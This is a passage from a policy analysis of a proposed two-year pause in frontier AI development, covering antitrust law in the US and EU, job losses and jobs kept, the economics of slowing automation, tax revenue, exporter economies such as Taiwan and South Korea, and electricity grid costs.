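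A company might regret having to fight such a case even if it won. Suppose a court found that an unlawful slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for two years. The damages would be $480 million, which US law triples to $1.44 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so made the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman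 Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements, including the rival leaders' endorsements of the essay.

The weak point of the case seems to be that praising a competitor's essay is not the same as promising to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs may find more help in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), where Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies had been working together for several weeks. Companies can discuss safety without promising anything about speed, but a court might want to know what these companies said.

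### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, even though they had not fixed prices, because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement to hold back AI capabilities could look similar, except that cleaner exhaust would have protected the public, while more capable AI might endanger it.

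The treaty offers a clearer defence than American law. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is legal if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. In 2000 the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient machines, counting both cleaner air and lower electricity bills as benefits.

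These conditions would be harder for an AI pause to meet. Unlike the washing-machine makers, who could still compete to build better machines, AI companies would be unable to compete on the capability of new models. The AI companies would have to argue that price and service provide enough competition, and that avoiding a disaster counts as a benefit to consumers. A short delay to fix a known fault would be much easier to defend than a two-year halt.

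### The ways out and the official response

Amodei saw the legal problem from the start. His September essay calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. He asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would not cover a promise to stop training. Law360 describes a much broader request by AI companies, which asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

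Officials were mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

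Congress has been more open to narrower antitrust exemptions. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would exempt laboratories from antitrust law when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. An exemption for sharing threat information would help companies warn each other about an attack but would not let them agree to a pause.

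Companies could also seek official clearance without a new law. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but saw value in such guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a letter from one agency doesn't stop subscribers or states from suing, so relying on one for a full pause would be risky. European companies face a similar problem because they normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies under Article 101(3), though the Commission can offer informal guidance.

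The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to help companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to increase supply, and it is unclear whether the Act would also protect an agreement that reduces supply, such as a pause in AI development.

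Legislation that requires companies to stop would solve most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and, in the near term, the least likely. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that included a speed limit and pacing, which companies could obey without an antitrust exemption.

### An exemption or a rule for everyone

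An exemption looks easier because the government only has to give permission. The main risk is that companies will use safety talks to keep prices up. One of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Suppose AI companies sell $200 billion of services a year, and an exemption leads to prices 5% higher. If customers buy 5% less as a result, they pay about $9.5 billion more for what they still buy, which is a transfer to the companies. The social cost comes from the purchases that no longer happen. If running the models costs 60% of the old price, this loss is a little over $4 billion a year. Suppose also that a rule for everyone costs $500 million a year in inspections and paperwork, though a voluntary agreement would need inspectors as well. The rule is much cheaper than the exemption in this case, but if the exemption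 raised prices by only 0.5%, its social cost would be about $400 million, close to that of the rule. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small effect on prices can cost more than inspections.

A rule also binds companies that would refuse to join a voluntary agreement, which removes some of the temptation to stay out. A European law requiring the halt would also protect companies from European competition law, which an American exemption would not do. The main risk of a rule is that the government writes it badly and then takes years to fix it. One of the Chamber's experts therefore prefers guidance to legislation, because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology changes.

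For a full two-year halt, a rule is better than official guidance, if a legislature can pass one. Guidance is more useful for smaller things, such as sharing test results or warning competitors about a dangerous fault. Even under a rule, regulators would have to be careful with the logs of each company's chip use. If competitors could read them, they would learn how much spare capacity their rivals had and how far those rivals could afford to cut prices.

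## Counting jobs lost and jobs kept

Some people who build data centres, make the equipment inside them or do AI research would lose their jobs in a pause. Others, mostly in offices and call centres, would keep their jobs a while longer because better models would have taken over more of their work. The two groups barely overlap, so a single net figure would hide who loses and who benefits. It would offset an electrician's layoff in Ohio against a junior accountant's continued employment in Boston, which does not help the electrician.

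### The workers a pause would hurt

US employment statistics have no separate category for any of these workers, so the counts here are rough. Builders are the easiest to estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) puts data centres at 2.3% of US construction spending, or about $50 billion a year. The same share of the country's roughly 8.3 million construction workers is about 190,000 people. An estimate based on labour costs also gives about 190,000. Bernstein and Bloom put labour at just under half of a data centre's construction cost, which is about $24 billion of the annual spending, and this estimate assumes each worker costs $125,000 a year, including benefits. Neither method counts the people who build power stations and transmission lines for data centres.

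The United States imports most of the equipment. If American factories supply a tenth of the remaining $790 billion or so of yearly investment, and each worker accounts for $400,000 of output, that production employs about 200,000 people. Frontier research employs far fewer, at a guess 20,000.

In the middle case for investment, companies cut their spending by 18%. The table applies that cut to builders and equipment makers. It assumes that a fifth of researchers lose their jobs, since the reference pause still allows safety research and work on cheaper inference.

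| Group | US workers now | Jobs lost, middle case | How long the loss probably lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre builders | 190,000 | 34,000 | Months for most, longer in towns with little other work |
| Chip and equipment makers | 200,000 | 36,000 | Until orders return, around the end of the pause |
| AI researchers | 20,000 | 4,000 | Short, though research teams may not re-form |

Construction jobs end with each project even in a boom, so a builder loses the next project, and how much that hurts depends on where they live. Union officials told Fortune (2026) that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of an electricians' local in the Washington area. An 18% cut would be much harder to absorb there than in a city where data centres provide only a small share of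 the work.

The table leaves out waiters, shop workers and others who lose work because builders and shareholders spend less. An estimate based on lost output includes them. When output falls by 1%, employers usually cut jobs by only about 0.5%, because they shorten hours and keep people they would struggle to replace. In the middle case, output falls by $120 billion in 2027, or about 0.36% of GDP. Half of that percentage, applied to roughly 160 million jobs, is about 290,000 jobs. In 2028 the loss shrinks to $40 billion and about 95,000 jobs, not far from the 74,000 in the table. The total for the two years is about 380,000 job-years, where a job-year is one person's work for one year.

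### A check from the Gulf of Mexico

Federal economists used a similar method in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for a planned six months. They estimated that drilling operators would spend $1.8 billion less over that period. They then applied a multiplier for suppliers and local shops, and forecast that the Gulf Coast might temporarily have 8,000 to 12,000 fewer jobs. They expected most of the jobs to return once drilling resumed.

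The economist Joseph Aldy later compared employment in the affected counties with employment elsewhere. He found a net increase in both employment and wages in Louisiana's coastal parishes, especially those that depended most on oil.

The numbers differ partly because the forecast covered only the moratorium, whereas Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium. BP, the oil company responsible, spent billions of dollars on the clean-up and hired local people and boats to do it. Drilling companies also kept many of their crews on to do repairs, because they expected to need them again within months. Aldy's result therefore doesn't prove that the moratorium was harmless, but it does show that a forecast based only on cancelled spending can be wrong even about whether local employment will rise or fall, because other spending may arrive and employers may keep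 skilled workers.

This case suggests that the estimate of 380,000 job-years for an AI pause may be too high, because the reference pause also has a fixed end date, which gives employers the same reason to keep their staff. But two years is a long time to pay people to do repairs, and no company would be paying for a clean-up. I would not cut the estimate by much based on one case.

### What the unions want

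Building unions have mostly fought a ban on new data centres, a policy that would hurt their members far more than a halt to training. In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any such ban. North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella body representing more than 3 million workers, has been among the strongest supporters of data centres. Union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

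Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members. National Nurses United has endorsed Senator Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres, and the president of the flight attendants' union supports slowing down, although the union has not formally backed the bill. The American Federation of Teachers wants safeguards without a moratorium. The AFL-CIO, to which all these unions belong, avoided taking a side. At its June convention, according to Bloomberg Law, it demanded union labour on data-centre projects, fair payment for energy and water, and protections for workers whose employers use AI.

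Bernstein and Bloom think a pause in construction could also benefit builders by giving them time to negotiate project labor agreements, which set wages and working rules before construction starts and rule out strikes. These agreements might improve later jobs, but they wouldn't replace the wages electricians lose during the pause. Under the reference pause, unions would have less to fear because construction remains legal, though they would still lose work if companies stopped ordering buildings.

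### Who has lost work to AI so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's data to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

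Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which is consistent with AI being a cause. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

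Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They use government records to compare young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtract the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers in exposed industries have fallen behind by about 16%. With the same method, they find declines of about 15% and 18% during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when language models can't have been the cause.

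The recent case differs in that older workers in exposed industries seem to have kept their jobs, whereas after the earlier recessions they lost jobs too. This would make sense if AI can do a beginner's work but not yet an expert's, but an ordinary hiring freeze that spares existing staff would also explain it. In a second test, using survey data, Meng and Chen find a relative decline of either 12% or 2%, depending on how they combine the occupations.

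Studies that look at which firms adopted AI could give stronger evidence, but they disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted it, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no such decline linked to adoption in Denmark.

The largest shortfall cited is 1.5 million American white-collar jobs, measured against the growth trend before the pandemic. The figure comes from a November report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall. White-collar employment may also be recovering. Professional and business services gained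 about 70,000 jobs in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026), though one month of data is not enough to establish a recovery.

Call centres offer a clearer case, because chatbots have answered routine questions for years. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing. Only 10.8% of the workers there who move on reach technical support, software or similar higher-paid jobs. Half end up in other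 customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The timing could still be a coincidence, and some call centres may gain from AI. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI can make it easier to move work between countries by helping with language. A company might then replace some staff in a rich country with a chatbot and others with people in Manila, which would count as jobs lost in the rich country and jobs gained in the Philippines.

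AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners in some occupations. No one knows how much of the 1.5 million it explains, but a third seems a reasonable middle value because the researchers name two other possible causes.

### Why the losses would continue during a pause

Much of that displacement comes from models that already exist and would stay in use if training halted. Firms take years to adapt to a new technology. They have to connect a model to their records, test it, rewrite procedures and wait for contracts to expire. The call-centre decline began with models far weaker than today's, so today's have probably not had their full effect. TP, a large call-centre operator, is seeking €150–170 million in yearly savings from a programme of AI and cost cuts, which it could continue during a pause.

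The freed chips could even speed this up if they made inference cheaper, because some firms would then automate work that is now too expensive to give to a model. But employers might also hire more beginners if they knew that no better model would arrive for two years. Some may now be leaving posts empty because they expect AI to fill them soon.

A rough estimate of the jobs that a pause would keep multiplies four numbers:

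jobs kept = yearly growth of the shortfall × AI's share × share that needs better models × 2 years

If the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs opened after April 2023, it has grown by about 430,000 jobs a year. If AI causes a third of that growth and half of AI's future effect depends on models better than today's, about 140,000 more people would be in these jobs at the end of 2028 with the pause than without it. If AI causes a tenth of the growth and only a quarter of its future effect depends on better models, the figure is about 20,000. If displacement becomes four times as fast, AI causes all of it, and three quarters of its effect depends on better models, the figure is about 2.6 million. It would be higher still if AI would otherwise automate most office work by 2028.

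The number of jobs kept rises steadily from zero, so its average over the two-year pause is half its final level. Two years at that average gives as many job-years as the final number of jobs, so the same figures also give the job-years kept during the pause. Some people would keep their jobs beyond 2028, until the delayed models arrived and firms adopted them.

### The economic case for slowing automation

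*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms can automate too fast on efficiency grounds alone, regardless of whether the outcome is fair. Economists usually assume, by contrast, that a government should allow automation that raises total output and compensate the losers.

Their argument depends on timing. When a firm automates an occupation, the workers' pay falls at once, then partly recovers over the following years as they move into other occupations, often after a spell of unemployment or retraining. A worker who expects to earn more later would like to borrow now to pay the rent, but banks rarely lend against a job someone doesn't have yet. Money in the early years is therefore worth far more to displaced workers than to the firm's owners, who can borrow and save freely. The firm ignores this difference when it decides how much to automate.

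As an invented example, suppose automating a task costs workers $10,000 this year and produces a gain of $12,000 in five years. At an interest rate of 2%, the gain is worth about $10,900 today, so the firm goes ahead. A worker who has run out of savings might discount future money at 10%. To that worker the gain is worth about $7,500 today, so even receiving all of it in five years would not make up for losing $10,000 now.

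Slowing automation for a while leaves these workers with more income when they need it most, while the owners lose relatively little. In a version of the model fitted to the US economy since 1980, the best policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and disappears by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation is complete after 22 years instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, others lose 0.19%, and society as a whole gains 0.20%.

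This gain is small and sensitive to the modelling. In a 2022 working paper with the same title, Beraja and Zorzi had estimated it at 4%, twenty times as much. They also note that their result doesn't require a net tax on automation. In countries that subsidise it, a temporary cut in the subsidy could be enough.

The model supports a gradual slowdown better than a two-year halt. A slowdown helps by spreading displacement out so that people have time to move to other jobs. A halt postpones some of the displacement, which may then happen faster than it would have without the halt if companies resume research with a large stock of unused chips. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing down when automation cuts wages more quickly, so a rushed restart could bring back the problem the halt was meant to ease. A halt also blocks AI models that would have helped workers along with those that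 would have replaced them.

Another mismatch is that the model describes workers who lose income when their occupation is automated, while the people losing out so far seem to be beginners who aren't getting hired. Beginners have less experience to lose by switching to another field, but they also have fewer savings and often no claim to unemployment benefits, so it isn't obvious which group a delay would help more.

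### Whether compensation would cost less

The usual reply is that a government could pay displaced workers directly and let the technology advance. Wage insurance, for example, pays someone who takes a lower-paid job part of the lost wages for a few years. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, the worker receives $7,500 a year.

Beraja and Zorzi compared wage supplements with a tax that slows automation. To give workers whose jobs are automated the same benefit as the tax, the government would have to pay each of them about $19,000 in today's money. The total for the 1980 workforce would be $1.1 trillion, while Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for the existing programme that helps workers hurt by trade. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that wage supplements would be a costly substitute for slowing automation.

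That total is so large because it covers more than half of all workers during decades of change. The reference pause would keep about 140,000 people in their jobs in the middle case. Paying each of them $100,000 would cost $14 billion, less than a tenth of the $160 billion of output lost to the pause. The payments are also mostly a transfer, so their social cost is even smaller. If protecting jobs were the only reason for a pause, compensation would be a much better policy.

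Getting the money to the right people is harder. Wage insurance depends on a previous wage, so a graduate who never got a first job receives nothing. Officials would also struggle to tell which unfilled vacancies AI had caused. Retraining could reach beginners, but Beraja and Zorzi point out that such programmes have a mixed record. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that workers bargain best when employers compete for them.

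*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that automate too much, finds that a tax on profits pays for compensation without slowing automation. A firm that keeps a fraction (1 − t) of its profit π maximises (1 − t)π, and the level of automation that maximises this also maximises π. Whether the tax's lack of effect on automation is an advantage depends on whether the government wants to slow automation.

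Many economists want governments to prepare for displacement, but this doesn't mean they want a pause. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. It warns that AI could transform the economy far faster than the Industrial Revolution did and may bring "large-scale job displacement" along with major gains in living standards. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), it calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The statement is broad enough for supporters of a pause and supporters of wage insurance to sign, and its signatories include employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

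The two-year reference pause eliminates about 380,000 US job-years in the middle case, with a range of 14,000 to 2.9 million based on the low and high estimates of lost output. It also preserves about 140,000 job-years that better models would have displaced, with a range of 20,000 to 2.6 million. The lost wages are already part of the lost output, so they do not add to the total cost.

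## Working out the effect on public finances and trade

A pause would reduce tax revenue wherever people earn money from AI. The United States has the largest sums at stake, but they are small compared with its national budget. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would lose far more relative to its income.

### How a pause reaches a treasury

When output falls, people pay less tax on wages, profits and spending, and some claim benefits. US governments at all levels collect about a quarter of GDP in tax. With benefits included, each dollar of lost output probably costs them about 30 cents, so the middle estimate of $160 billion in lost output would cost them about $48 billion. Unemployment benefits would account for only about $1.5 billion of this if half of the 290,000 people out of work in 2027 each drew $10,000.

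Tax on share gains depends on share prices, which can fall sharply while output hardly changes. Shareholders choose when to sell and usually pay the tax the following spring, so much of the drop in revenue from a 2027 price fall would come in 2028.

A pause could raise corporate tax revenue at first. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. A profitable company that cancels $100 million of servers loses that deduction and owes $21 million more tax that year at the 21% federal rate. The government would lose some of this gain later, because the servers would have earned taxable profits.

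Borrowing would probably become cheaper too. The middle case reverses about a third of the boom's extra investment. Based on Furman's estimate of the boom's effect on interest rates, that might lower them by 0.1 percentage points. The US Treasury refinances roughly $10 trillion of debt each year, so it would save about $10 billion a year. Bondholders would lose the same amount, making this a transfer.

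A rescue of failing companies is harder to predict, and it would cost the government less than the amount paid out. In the financial crisis of 2008, the US government paid out about $443 billion through its main rescue programme. The Congressional Budget Office puts the eventual loss at about $31 billion, because most recipients repaid the money. Loans to neoclouds might lose a larger share, since ageing chips are poor collateral.

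### California's dependence on technology shares

California taxes high earners heavily, and many of them receive part of their pay in shares. An employee who receives shares owes income tax on what they are worth that day. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, explains that employers usually sell some of the shares at once and send the proceeds to the tax authorities. A fall in the share price therefore reduces the state's revenue almost immediately.

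Stock pay at ten large technology companies now brings California about $14 billion a year, or 13% of the income tax that employers withhold from pay, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes*. This stock pay also accounts for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. The figures exclude Anthropic, which has only just gone public.

The dependence goes beyond stock pay. In the last quarter of 2022, during a market slump, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier, although employment and wages had hardly changed. Stock pay at the big technology companies explained only a small part of the drop. Capital gains are also volatile. The State of California's *Revenue Estimates* (2026) put them at $287 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure and equal to 8% of personal income. In the past 30 years, they have reached a share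 that high only during the dot-com boom, the housing bubble and the pandemic surge, and they fell substantially after each.

The same document estimates that a lasting market fall of more than 20% would cost the state $15–20 billion over its budget period, even without a recession. The middle case for investors is a fall of about 4%, and scaling the state's estimate down in proportion gives a loss of $3–4 billion. The true loss would probably be somewhat larger, because the fall would be concentrated in the companies that employ Californians. Schools would bear part of the loss, because the funding set aside for schools and community colleges drops by about 40 cents for every dollar of lost revenue, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025).

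The state's latest forecast includes a scenario, similar to a severe version of the pause, in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) estimates that this would produce annual deficits of more than $30 billion, which the state's reserves and borrowing capacity could not cover. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) puts the 2028–29 deficit in this scenario at $35 billion.

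The crash adds only about $20 billion to California's deficit, because the office expects a deficit of $15 billion in the same year without one. Quoting the full $35 billion as the cost of a pause to the state would therefore overstate it. The office also thinks the boom is probably a bubble. If share prices would have crashed in 2027 anyway, the pause is responsible for little of even the $20 billion.

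Still, a $15 billion gap is already serious. The head of the office, Gabe Petek, told reporters that closing it would mean scrapping essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or imposing a new tax larger than the existing one on top earners. A few billion dollars more would therefore hurt, especially since California has to balance its budget and can't borrow as easily as the federal government during a downturn.

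### The total for US governments

California's figures also allow a rough estimate of the national loss of tax on share gains and stock pay. Californians receive about a sixth of the country's capital gains, and federal tax rates on gains are roughly twice the state's. A loss of about $3.6 billion in California therefore implies a federal loss of about $43 billion. The states' losses bring the total to about $50 billion.

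| US public finances over two years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less tax on output, more benefits | $2 billion | $48 billion | $360 billion |
| Less tax on share gains and stock pay | $0 | $50 billion | $170 billion |
| Extra tax from smaller equipment deductions | −$4 billion | −$20 billion | $0 |
| Cheaper borrowing | $0 | −$20 billion | $0 |
| Net cost | about zero | $58 billion | $530 billion |

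The low and middle cases assume that half of the cancelled equipment would have gone to companies with taxable profits. The high case assumes that companies are making losses and that frightened lenders keep interest rates up. None of the cases includes a rescue.

The middle figure is $29 billion a year, less than 2% of a federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion. The effect on national finances is therefore a weak argument against the reference pause, unless the pause also causes a market crash.

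### Countries that sell the equipment

In the middle case, American companies would cancel $113 billion of foreign orders each year. Taiwan and South Korea would lose most of these orders, and both economies are unusually dependent on them.

Two technology categories made up 83% of Taiwan's record $96.76 billion in exports in October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). Taiwan's statistics agency expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, the fastest since 1978, and by 6.51% in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). A research institute found that AI suppliers have received most of the gains (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026). These suppliers would presumably also take most of the losses from a pause.

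Chips made up 51.8% of South Korea's exports in November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026) puts exports at about half of the economy, so chip exports are equivalent to roughly a quarter of it. That figure overstates how much the economy depends on AI chip exports, because exports contain imported parts and not all of the chips go into AI data centres.

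The table estimates the output these countries would lose each year. It assumes that Taiwan receives half of the cancelled foreign orders and keeps half of their value, with the rest going to foreign parts makers and Nvidia's profits. It also assumes that South Korea receives a fifth of the orders and keeps three quarters of their value. The Netherlands depends on one company, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML's sales were nearly €33 billion in 2025, a little under 3% of Dutch GDP. The table assumes that a third of these sales depend on AI and that half their value stays in the country.

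| Yearly output lost, as a share of GDP | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 3% | 12% |
| South Korea | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Netherlands | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| United States | 0.1% | 1% |

In the middle case, Taiwan would lose about 25 times as much as the United States relative to income. Its economy would still grow in 2027, but at about half the expected rate. In the high case, it would have a deep recession. ASML's customers plan factories years ahead, so many would probably keep their orders through a halt with a fixed end date.

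For South Korea, the price of memory chips may matter more than the number sold. 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*, attributes part of the export boom to shortages, which pushed the contract price of a standard memory chip from $45 in July to $51 in November. At November's rate, South Korea sells about $756 billion of chips a year. A 10% fall in price would cost it about $76 billion a year, nearly 4% of GDP, even if it sold as many chips. Buyers of phones, laptops and servers around the world would gain that money. It is hard to say how far prices would fall, because fewer orders might only shorten the queue of buyers while the shortage lasts.

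Exporters would also struggle to find other buyers, because the reference pause binds both the United States and China. The two countries account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that Kurtenbach (2026) covers in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The estimates above count only American orders, so they are probably too low.

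South Korea has sources of growth besides chips, since its other exports rose 35% over the year. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reports that the country's industry minister wants to develop more of them. However, building new industries takes much longer than starting a pause.

### Hosts, developers and users

The Gulf states plan some of the world's largest data centres, including a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. By an industry rule of thumb, each gigawatt costs $50 billion, or about 9% of the United Arab Emirates' annual GDP. Most of that money pays for imported chips, so cancelling the project would reduce the country's output by much less than the project's cost. The larger risk is to Gulf state investment funds, which own stakes in American AI laboratories.

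A pause would also come at a bad time for these countries, because the war in the Middle East has cut their oil and gas exports. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Governments that hoped data centres would replace some of their oil income would have to wait longer, though a government short of cash may not mind paying for chips later.

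China would lose research and some of its investment in data centres, but it would also import fewer chips. Good figures on its chip spending are scarce, but South Korea's total exports to China reached $30.62 billion in November, more than its exports to the United States, which suggests that the spending is large. Because American developers would also stop, China would not fall further behind them or catch up.

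Countries that mainly use AI rather than develop it would lose little at first. They would keep today's models and probably pay less for them and for memory chips. Their main loss would be the better models that would otherwise have arrived during the pause.

### Power plants and grid lines

Existing data centres keep running in the reference pause, so only power capacity built for new ones could stand idle. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the middle case cancels about three gigawatts of US data centres a year, or six over the two years. New gas plants and lines for six gigawatts might cost $18 billion. If interest, profit and repayments came to 10% of that each year, the idle capacity would cost $1.8 billion a year, a small fraction of the roughly $500 billion a year that Americans spend on electricity. In the high case, 29 gigawatts stand idle and the cost is nearly $9 billion a year.

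Those costs would fall mostly on places that had prepared for large new campuses. Take a utility that has fixed costs of $5 billion a year and sells 50 billion kilowatt-hours to ordinary customers. It adds plants and lines costing $1 billion a year for data centres that expect to use another 15 billion kilowatt-hours. (These figures are invented and leave out fuel.)

| | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour for ordinary customers |
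|---|---|
| Before the new plants | 10 cents |
| Data centres arrive as planned | 9.2 cents |
| Data centres never arrive, other customers pay | 12 cents |
| Data centres never arrive but must pay 85% of their expected bill | 9.6 cents |

Regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of plants that seemed sensible when it built them, so if a data centre uses less power than expected and has no contract to cover the shortfall, other customers pay. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres served by AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the demand that utilities are planning for is evidently speculative, and plants built to meet it could stand idle even without a pause in AI development.

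A minimum payment protects households only if the company that owes it stays solvent. If a neocloud goes bankrupt during the pause, the utility may have to recover the money from its other customers. Where a data centre builds its own gas turbines, its owners and lenders bear the loss.

Many power plants could sell their electricity to other buyers. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the price paid to power plants for being available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27, and the grid's independent monitor attributes much of the increase to data centres. A pause would ease that pressure on prices, and customers would gain what plant owners lost. But a power line to a site where the data centre was never built would be of no use to anyone else.

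### Whether poorer countries lose access or gain time

AI has done little so far for many poor countries. The IMF calculates that 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in its April report. The strongest performers supply AI hardware and are not very vulnerable to the energy shock. Poor countries that import energy and have few links to the AI industry are doing worst, with higher import bills and weaker currencies. They have few chip exports to lose, and lower interest rates could help those with large debts. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) lists debt among the main risks. But AI investment is offsetting part of the energy shock to the world economy, and a sharp fall in that investment would reduce demand for what these countries export.

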